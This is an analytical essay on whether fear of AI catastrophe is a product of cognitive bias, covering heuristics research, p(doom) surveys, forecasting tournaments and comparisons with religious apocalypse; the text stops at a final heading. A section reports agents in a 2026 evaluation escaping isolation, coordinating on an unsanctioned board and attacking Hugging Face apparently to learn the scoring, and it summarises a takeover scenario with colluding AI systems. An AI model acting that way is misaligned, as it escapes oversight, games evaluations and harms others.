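# The argument that fear of AI catastrophe is a product of cognitive bias

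## The 2008 chapter on bias and how critics turned it around

A number of researchers and writers believe that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. They call a danger of that size an existential risk, and many of them state a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most of their critics dispute the claims about the technology. Some look instead at the people making the estimates, and argue that fear of AI catastrophe is a product of cognitive bias, a systematic error of judgement of the kind that psychologists can reproduce in experiments. The argument runs roughly like this:

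1. People judge unfamiliar risks with mental shortcuts, above all by how easily examples come to mind and by how good or bad the thing makes them feel.
2. AI catastrophe has the features that make those shortcuts overshoot. It is vivid and frightening, films have rehearsed it for decades, and it resembles religious stories about the end of the world.
3. Estimates of the danger are therefore too high.
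4. People should cut them.

Psychologists have decades of evidence for premise 1, and few people on either side dispute it. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a claim about how one particular fear arises, so general findings about human judgement cannot establish it.

The psychology comes from research on heuristics and biases, which studies the rules of thumb people use for quick judgements and the errors that follow. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applied that research to threats to humanity's survival. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, and he used the research mainly to explain why people give such dangers too little attention. Critics now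 use the same findings to explain why he and others focus on these dangers too much.

### The experiments

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, yet most people guess the reverse, because words beginning with R are easier to recall. The habit also affects judgements of danger. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that they overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. People thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many, and that homicide killed more than either diabetes or stomach cancer. In 1979 Combs and Slovic tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers. The errors in people's estimates correlated with the papers'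 selective reporting at .85 and .89, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

These very high correlations are the critics' best support for blaming media coverage, but they don't establish the cause. Violent deaths may interest both editors and readers, which would produce the same pattern even if newspapers misled no one. The correlations also reflect errors in both directions, since the subjects underestimated common causes of death that rarely make news.

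With the affect heuristic, a person judges both risks and benefits by one overall good or bad feeling. Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 with technologies such as nuclear power. They gave people information designed to raise or lower either the perceived risk or the perceived benefit, then checked whether the other changed. Logically it should not have, but people who learned that the risk was high came to think the benefit was low, and people who learned that the benefit was low came to think the risk was high. Time pressure made the link much stronger. Ganzach's 2001 study of financial analysts suggests that a lack of information does too. The analysts rated unfamiliar stocks as either safe and profitable or risky and unprofitable, whereas with familiar stocks they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts. Advanced AI is much more like an unfamiliar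 stock than a familiar one.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating a detailed story as more likely than a less detailed claim that it entails, even though P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. Of these, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Some psychologists suspected that the students had misread the question, so a later version used dice and real money. Students won $25 if the sequence they picked turned up within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Among 125 students, 65 percent bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although every appearance of the longer sequence contains the shorter one.

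Professionals made the same mistake. At the Second International Congress on Forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow, and they gave significantly higher probabilities. This may be the most useful experiment in the chapter for the critics, because a specialist who spends years writing out how an AI might seize power has no obvious protection against finding the story more likely as it gains detail.

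### What Yudkowsky used them for

Most of the examples in the 2008 chapter show bias making people underestimate risk. Yudkowsky begins with people who live on flood plains. They tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and they turn down insurance even when it is heavily subsidized. Dams and levees prevent the small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so an estimate of that risk based on memory should be too low.

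Other findings are more about how people respond to a danger than how they estimate it. When Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People's concern hardly grew with the number of birds, and Yudkowsky thought the same would be true of a danger to billions of people. He also cited experiments in which Latané and Darley let smoke seep under the door of a waiting room. When people were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two accomplices who ignored it. On this account, people who ask "if the danger is real, why isn't anyone doing something?" are part of the problem, because everyone is waiting to see whether anyone else reacts.

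Yudkowsky also uses the arithmetic of combined events to argue that people neglect extinction risk. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven independent steps will all succeed, which is about 48 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. They tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent dangers will cause a disaster, which is about 52 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. Extinction within a century could happen in any of several ways, so people should tend to underestimate its probability. A reassurance that depends on five safeguards all holding will sound safer than it is, because people tend to overestimate the chance that all five will hold.

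Yudkowsky also applied the research to his own side. He complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and he called the mistake "generalization from fictional evidence", in which people know the film is invented but recall it as though it were a precedent. He also withdrew an old forecast of his own, calling it "complete gibberish". It had given a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. These passages closely resemble what critics say today. But he also listed films among the reasons people neglect existential risk, because in films somebody usually saves the world.

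The experiments don't establish whether these biases make people overestimate or underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe. Availability lowers the estimate of someone who searches memory for an extinction and finds none, but raises it if they recall *The Terminator*. People see more risk in a technology they dislike and less in one they are enthusiastic about. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once expected more benefit from AI than from any other technology and had felt no anxiety about it. Extra detail can make either a takeover or a plan for preventing one sound more likely to succeed. To get from premise 1 to premise 3, a critic has to show that these biases raise the estimates at issue more than they lower them.

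The critic also has to say how much bias has distorted estimates of the risk. Lichtenstein and colleagues could call their subjects' answers wrong because they had mortality statistics to check them against. No such statistics exist for AI catastrophe, and in 2008 Yudkowsky could find no experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Without them, premise 4 doesn't establish the size of the correction. The research might justify cutting a p(doom) of 20 percent to 15 percent or to 0.1 percent, or raising it. Yudkowsky ends the chapter by warning readers not to enjoy diagnosing other people's biases too much.

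### Who made the reversed argument

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made an early comparison between the hopes of AI enthusiasts and Jewish and Christian apocalypse in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), and later writers extended it to the enthusiasts' fears. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker repeated a case he had been making since 2018 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), part of an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. Part of the complaint has support inside the industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected to the "language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" used by some of the loudest voices in the debates of 2023 and 2024, though he credited others with having thought soberly about the risks for years.

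The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned only then that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or sometimes far higher.

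Lichtenberg (2026), also in *Fortune*, pointed out that more senior people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference to reach and political timing. That fits the availability account of public alarm rather well, since an old argument had reached a new audience. The account fits the specialists less well. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and be made safe, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had worked on the question for a decade, so a viral post is a poor explanation for his change of mind.

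Two replies to the alarm soon followed. On 15 September, Nathan Hamiel answered Coxon in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) with an argument nearly identical to premise 2. He argued that films about murderous robots make viewers think the scenario is more likely and give them a false sense that they understand it. On 18 September, the political scientist John Mueller, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), compared the talk of a 10 percent chance of extinction to earlier alarms that proved false, including the claim that the next war after 1918 would wipe out European civilization and Hans Morgenthau's 1979 prediction of a nuclear world war.

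Hamiel also objects that people who predict doom never give specifics. This is in tension with the conjunction fallacy, which is an objection to scenarios with too much detail. The bare claim that AI will somehow cause extinction may have no evidence behind it, but it cannot be less probable than any particular story of how that happens. A critic can fairly ask for a mechanism, but cannot then treat its detail as a reason to think the bare claim less likely.

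### How often people give this reason

These critics are prominent, but their argument seems to be uncommon among people who discuss AI risk at length. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, and they have since extended the analysis to episodes from April 2018 through March 2026. They had three language models break each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them.

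The models found 209 conclusions about extinction risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. At most four of the 87 optimistic chains of reasoning explained the fear by its psychological or cultural origins. Two speakers said that a century of robot fiction and differences in culture had conditioned people to expect a takeover. One blamed the status anxiety of prominent men in science who are used to being the cleverest person in the room, and another called talk of doom an error resembling religious belief. The optimists' most common argument, made by ten speakers, was that AI has no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Eight speakers said that the real danger is human misuse.

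Psychological explanations were slightly more common on the other side. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial hold back work on safety, partly because no past catastrophe has taught people to worry. Yudkowsky took roughly the same position in 2008. The catalogue also contains some support for the critics, since four pessimistic speakers described a hostile uprising that Truong and colleagues summarize as following the *Terminator* or *Frankenstein* pattern. It is hard to tell from a summary whether those speakers got the idea from films or only used a familiar picture to explain it.

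The counts depend on how one sorts the arguments. For instance, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses extinction claims as religious speculation, but his reason is that nobody can test them, so his objection is more about evidence than psychology. The guests on one technology podcast are also a narrow sample, and they will talk a good deal about how AI works when the interviewer asks about it. Newspaper columns and blogs may well diagnose the other side's motives more often. The recordings also stop six months before Coxon's post, so they miss the period when the argument reached its largest audience.

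## Do vivid and frightening stories inflate the estimates?

A 2018 essay that Pinker adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* gives the fullest account of how a frightening story could lead to a high estimate. He argued that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes, so a probability of .01 or .0001 for something unprecedented only reflects how confident a person feels. People are also poor at judging small probabilities. They instead play out the scenario in their minds, and if a nuclear war and a robot uprising are equally easy to imagine, they may treat them as equally likely. The more ways they can imagine things going wrong, the higher they estimate the chance that something will.

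Pinker thought that availability inflates these estimates, and so does negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news and bad outcomes more weight than good ones. Commentators also have a reason to be gloomy, because predicting disaster makes them look serious and responsible, while a measured view makes them look complacent. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators have learned to profit from this.

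Most of this is plausible, but part of what Pinker describes is correct reasoning. Something bad is more likely to happen if there are more ways it could happen. People go wrong only if they overestimate the probability of each one, or count one danger several times under different names. Pinker offered no measurements of anyone's p(doom), so we can't tell from the essay how often people make either mistake.

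### A detailed story: "AI 2027"

The best-known recent story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research. In one of the two endings, American and Chinese AI systems secretly make a deal, and in 2030 they release biological weapons that kill almost everyone, while drones hunt down the survivors. In the other, the company slows down and a small committee keeps control of the technology.

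Each added detail makes a story's extinction ending easier to picture but makes the whole story less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose a reader gives AI extinction a 2 percent chance, then finishes the story and gives that ending 10 percent. These estimates are inconsistent because the ending is one way for AI to cause extinction. The reader can cut the 10 percent to below 2, or raise the 2 percent to at least 10. The story may have inflated the second estimate, as critics assume, or it may have shown the reader a danger that the first estimate left out. Identifying the conjunction fallacy isn't enough to determine which number to change. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), a participant from the arts and humanities made the more modest point that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that doesn't make them the greatest risk.

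*AI 2027* also has a detailed ending in which people keep control, so if detail inflates estimates, that ending should seem too likely as well. The scenario may not frighten many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people underestimate exponential growth, so they find the speed of events in *AI 2027* unrealistic and dismiss it. The researchers want more public pressure for AI regulation, so they have no obvious motive to play down how well frightening stories work. But they did not measure what readers believed before and after reading the scenario.

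### Five steps or five routes

Pinker made a related complaint in 2023, in a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania. In the passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he says that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another. The deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". A simple sum shows why this matters. Suppose a catastrophe needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened:

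0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Critics tend to see AI catastrophe as depending on five conditions. Superintelligence must be possible, companies must build it, it must pursue harmful goals, people must fail to stop it, and it must be capable of defeating them. Even if each condition is likely, with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only about 33 percent.

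Defenders tend to see several separate routes to catastrophe. An AI system might seize power, someone might use one to design a pathogen, or governments might hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. Suppose there are five independent routes and each has a 5 percent chance:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23

Each route is unlikely, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 23 percent, because safety requires avoiding all of them.

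The critics' structure gives the higher answer in this example, so the inputs matter more than the choice of structure. If each step has a 60 percent chance, the first total falls to 8 percent, and if each route has a 1 percent chance, the second falls to 5 percent. The 23 percent figure assumes that the routes are independent. One underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, could determine the outcome of several routes at once, which would make the total risk lower. The two structures can also be combined, since each route has its own steps.

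Yudkowsky answered arguments of the first kind in 2016 with what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, or about 2 percent overall. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74 percent.

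Yudkowsky thought that people who reason like this make three mistakes. They forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened, and if Trump has won four stages, he is stronger than Silver believed. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. And they prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had deliberately left out other routes to revival because one was far more likely than the rest. His *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* also defends the method in general, because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans.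 Kaufman has a good case, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and one surprising election can't show that people usually do it badly. The preference for middling numbers can also distort the defenders' sum, because someone who won't go below 5 percent for any route to catastrophe can reach a frightening total by listing more routes.

### Audiences before and after

A few researchers have measured whether hearing the case for AI catastrophe changes people's views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About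 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

The audience's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent afterwards. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Sixty-one percent of the audience gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

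People who choose to attend a talk with that title are unusual, and this audience's starting estimate was ten times the 5 percent median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of being in the room, or of answering the same question again right after hearing a persuasive speaker, who was also one of the two people running the study.

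The results fit Pinker's account, since an hour of alarming talk moved newcomers' estimates in the direction he would predict. They fit equally well with the idea that the newcomers learned something. But before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the danger did not give significantly higher estimates than people who had heard little. This is harder for the critics to explain, because if each exposure to these stories raised the estimate, people who had heard more should have started higher. However, the audience was unusual, so this evidence is weak too.

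*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential-threat items raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence for a rise was weaker on a ten-point scale.

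Frightening news has a small effect on how people rate what AI could do, but the wording of that question mixed how likely AI was to cause a harm with whether it could. Hoes and Gilardi asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years, but the article's main text does not report how the existential items affected the answers about existential risks. Participants in the third experiment rated those risks as less likely than both immediate harms and benefits. To test Pinker's mechanism directly, researchers would have to give one group a dry version of an argument, a second group the same argument as a story, and a third group an equally vivid story in which AI goes well.

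### Researchers and forecasters

The critics care most about specialists' estimates, because governments and newspapers quote them. Kestin and Soares used Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) for comparison, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher numbers. A smaller group answered a narrower question, about the chance of the same outcome happening because humans fail to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10 percent.

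The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the experts seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy, and naming a mechanism may have doubled the estimate. But different people answered the two questions, and most people give round numbers, so a few different answers could move a median from 5 to 10. Even if the effect is real, correcting for it would only reduce 10 percent to 5, which is still a very large risk. A later round suggests that estimates have risen. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey gave the outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

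Answers from the public are far less stable. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, and their median estimate for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to give their estimate as "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

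This is a serious problem for anyone who quotes the public's p(doom), but it doesn't show that 2 percent is the inflated answer. People seldom use tiny fractions of a percent, so the first format may have raised their answers. The second included very rare events as examples, which may have lowered them. The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, and only for the public. People who have already thought about the risk would probably change their answers less.

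The tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, didn't materially change either side's views. The superforecasters hardly moved after months of hearing the specialists' case, which counts against the idea that hearing about catastrophe is enough to inflate an estimate, at least among people used to working with probabilities. It is weaker evidence about the specialists, who may have absorbed the stories years earlier.

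Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with what happened on four measures of AI progress, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes a 24.6 percent chance, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The specialists predicted too little progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, did worse. One might expect the specialists to have predicted too much if science fiction had given them an exaggerated idea of AI. They could still be wrong about the danger, since a system can be very capable without being dangerous. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and estimates of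 long-run risk.

### Whether anyone can justify the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to all of these estimates, including the low ones. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to use a reference class, a group of similar past cases, as insurers do when they count accidents among similar drivers. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers can when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining a physical model with records of small impacts. A forecaster who has neither can only ask people to trust their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is all anyone has for AI extinction.

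Forecasters usually earn that trust with a track record, but a record may not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure which is better. This is a strong argument against trusting an estimate of 1 percent over one in a million, but a weaker one against higher estimates. By their formula, several hundred forecasts would be enough to catch someone who never went below 20 percent, though not someone who exaggerated only about AI.

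Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety, and worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting. These reasons concern who makes the estimates and what they gain from them, so they don't depend on the influence of frightening stories. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some biases push estimates down, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside. They think people who want to restrict AI because of a high estimate have to defend that estimate. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't make the risk small, and people who call the risk negligible have no reference class to base that on either.

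In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) focuses more on what the estimates are for than on whether they are too high. Harford notes that the usual way to test a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, doesn't work for a forecast that everyone will die. People also make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful. A mainframe company once forecast world demand for computing power without seriously considering whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a regulator can't work out what to regulate from a p(doom).

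Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that avoids part of the problem. It uses AI forecasters to predict AI disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe the smaller losses and learn something about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

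### Biases that push estimates down

The biases Pinker lists all raise estimates of the risk. The 2008 chapter had already given reasons to expect underestimates, since nobody remembers a human extinction and in films somebody usually saves the world. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also think films have made the subject less credible, because audiences associate an AI takeover with superhero villains.

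A study tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. The study recommends using the availability heuristic deliberately, with stories of present harms such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. It tested what moves people to act rather than what they think will happen, and it was published ten months before Coxon's resignation post. Still, if extinction were as gripping a story as the critics suppose, it should not have come last.

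The affect heuristic also lowers the estimates of people who like AI or find it useful, and AI researchers have built their careers on AI. Kestin and Soares suggest that this choice of career could bias researchers toward low estimates, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to raise their estimates. Both effects are plausible, but neither pair measured them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read about AI safety.

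### Alarm after a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Harford wonders whether the break-in explains why people reacted so strongly to a post by the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, even though insiders had voiced similar fears before.

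The availability heuristic exaggerates recent and memorable events, but such an event can also be evidence. How far it should change an estimate depends on how much more likely such a break-in would be if AI were heading for catastrophe than if it were not. If someone's estimate is 5 percent and they think the break-in is twice as likely in the first case, their estimate should rise to just under 10 percent. Someone who expected incidents like this in either case shouldn't change their estimate, while someone who had thought agents would stay within their limits has more reason to change theirs.

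The break-in is fairly direct evidence that agents can escape isolation and work together in ways their developers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that they could defeat humanity, or would try to. People would overreact if they raised their estimates again each time they heard the story, or if they forgot the evaluations that made no news because agents stayed within their limits.

The language can also add to the alarm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people readily see intentions in things without minds. In one classic experiment, participants saw pursuit and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Words like "conspired" may therefore make the agents seem more like human enemies than they are. But however the event is described, hundreds of programs got past the barriers around them and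 attacked another company's computers.

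## Does AI doom repeat the pattern of religious apocalypse?

Some critics trace the fear of AI to religious accounts of the end of the world. They see it as a secular eschatology, a non-religious account that keeps the same shape. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, described the alarm as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism".

Critics can use the comparison to make three different claims. The first is that the story of AI doom has the same form as stories of religious apocalypse. The second is that people believe the story because that form appeals to them. The third is that the prophecy will fail because such prophecies always have. Critics sometimes move from the first claim to the third within a sentence or two, but a prediction can have the same form as a religious prophecy and still come true.

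### The shape of the story

Robert Geraci found the pattern in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Early Jews and Christians who felt alienated from the world expected God to end history, make a new world and raise the faithful in perfect bodies. In the books on AI, evolution does God's work, and people escape death by uploading their minds into machines. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the pattern to fears of extinction. The main steps compare roughly like this:

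| Step | In religion | In talk about AI | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Sin and suffering fill the world | Human bodies die and human minds are limited | People who fear extinction usually want to keep the present world |
| Prophets with special knowledge | God reveals the future to a few | A few researchers understand what is coming | The researchers publish their reasons and disagree with each other |
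| An imminent break | Tribulation and a last battle | AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence | Many forecasters give probabilities and revise their dates |
| Destruction or salvation | God judges each soul | Superintelligence kills everyone or frees them from want | An AI catastrophe would not spare the deserving |
| A transformed world | The kingdom of God | Abundance and digital immortality | After extinction, nobody is there to enjoy it |

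Thelot's version looks complete partly because it combines the beliefs of two groups. AI enthusiasts believe in the flawed body, the promise of escape and the final age of abundance, while people who fear AI believe in the risk of extinction. Thelot also describes the cataclysm as necessary for paradise. That is true in the Book of Revelation, but someone who wants to stop companies from building superintelligence is unlikely to think the disaster is necessary.

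The closest parallel to damnation came from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member suggested that a future superintelligence might torment copies of people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Other members noticed that this resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God in case he exists. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea. The usual case for AI risk doesn't depend on it.

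### An end with nothing after it

According to *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), for most of Western history almost everyone thought that humanity could not disappear for good. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes expected humans to vanish but then return as the cosmic cycle continued. Christianity made even a temporary disappearance close to unthinkable, since it taught that people had immortal souls and a place in God's plan. People began to take human extinction seriously only in the 19th century, as Christianity declined. Byron imagined an Earth without people in his 1816 poem "Darkness", and in the 1850s physicists realized that the second law of thermodynamics would eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

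James Hughes had described a similar change in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also includes Yudkowsky's. Hughes found few older movements that expected an end with no redemption. Even Ragnarok, the Norse story in which gods and humans are defeated, ends with a new earth and a few survivors living in peace. He thought the idea of an end without redemption became popular only in more secular times.

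AI extinction therefore lacks the part of the apocalypse that believers look forward to. Critics can answer that the modern story descends from the religious one and has lost its happy ending. That may be historically true, but the idea of extinction also came from evidence. Byron wrote during a summer ruined by a volcanic eruption, and the physicists were working out the consequences of a law of nature.

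### The hopes fit better than the fears

Hughes treats AI mainly as something people hope for. Most of the discussion is about the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. Kurzweil expects it in 2045. Some call it the "Techno-rapture", because early adopters of the technology would live long enough to upload their minds, while others might miss their chance. Hughes also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict such an escape from death expect it within their own lifetimes. The chapter's main example in its discussion of catastrophe is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 asked the world to give up certain work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology.

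Hughes lists four distortions to watch for: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, the fatalist belief that human action can't change the outcome, and the messianic belief that some person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the better world. These can lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it. Hughes also accepts that a very pessimistic person may be right, and calls the fear during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted".

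Fatalism poorly describes people who campaign for AI regulation, and it better fits some of those who welcome superintelligence. Torres's Truthdig article *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should embrace it. Torres also finds this attitude among some people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligence in the near future, but has said that he would accept the end of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligent beings that cared about one another, though he added that nobody faces that choice now.

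Torres thinks the resemblance to religion makes the danger greater, because people who believe digital beings should replace humans have the money, engineers and influence over AI companies to work towards fulfilling their own prophecy. The critics start from the same comparison but reach almost the opposite conclusion.

The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns, writing for the Social Science Research Council, also finds a prophetic tone among AI optimists. Marc Andreessen dismisses extinction claims as religious speculation, yet he repeatedly writes "we believe" in his 2023 manifesto praising AI. Amodei complained of religious language in warnings about AI, but has written that the peace and prosperity it could bring are "where humanity was already headed". Van Geuns treats "secular religion" as a sign of where people have placed their hopes for a better future, and objects to using the term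 as a "gotcha".

If resembling religion counts against a belief, it should count at least as heavily against the hope that AI will abolish death. A critic can consistently reject both that hope and the fear of catastrophe, and expect AI to turn out like earlier technologies, but using the comparison only against the fear is selective.

### Whether the drama explains the belief

Pinker makes the causal claim most directly. People have prophesied an imminent doomsday since at least the time of the Hebrew prophets, and stories of people punished for their technological ambition recur in Western fiction, from Prometheus to Frankenstein. He quotes the writer Eric Zencey: "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking." People who believe they live in the last days can feel that their actions matter to history.

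This could well be true of someone whose job is to prevent extinction, because few jobs could seem more important. It explains less about the thousands of AI researchers who gave a median estimate of 5 percent in a survey, because answering a survey gave them no part in the drama. Hughes also thinks the promise of something better motivates people far more than a guaranteed bad end, and a bare prediction of extinction has no such promise.

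Torres, as quoted by Van Geuns, offers a different cause, attributing the belief in a coming age of intelligence to atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion used to provide. This is an explanation of the hopes about AI, though a critic might extend it to the fears. A 2016 survey of LessWrong users gives it some support, since 84 percent held no religious views but only 30 percent came from families without religion, so many had presumably left a faith. However, many atheists who never think about AI have also left one, and the survey doesn't show whether former believers worry about AI more than people who grew up without religion.

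### From likeness to dismissal

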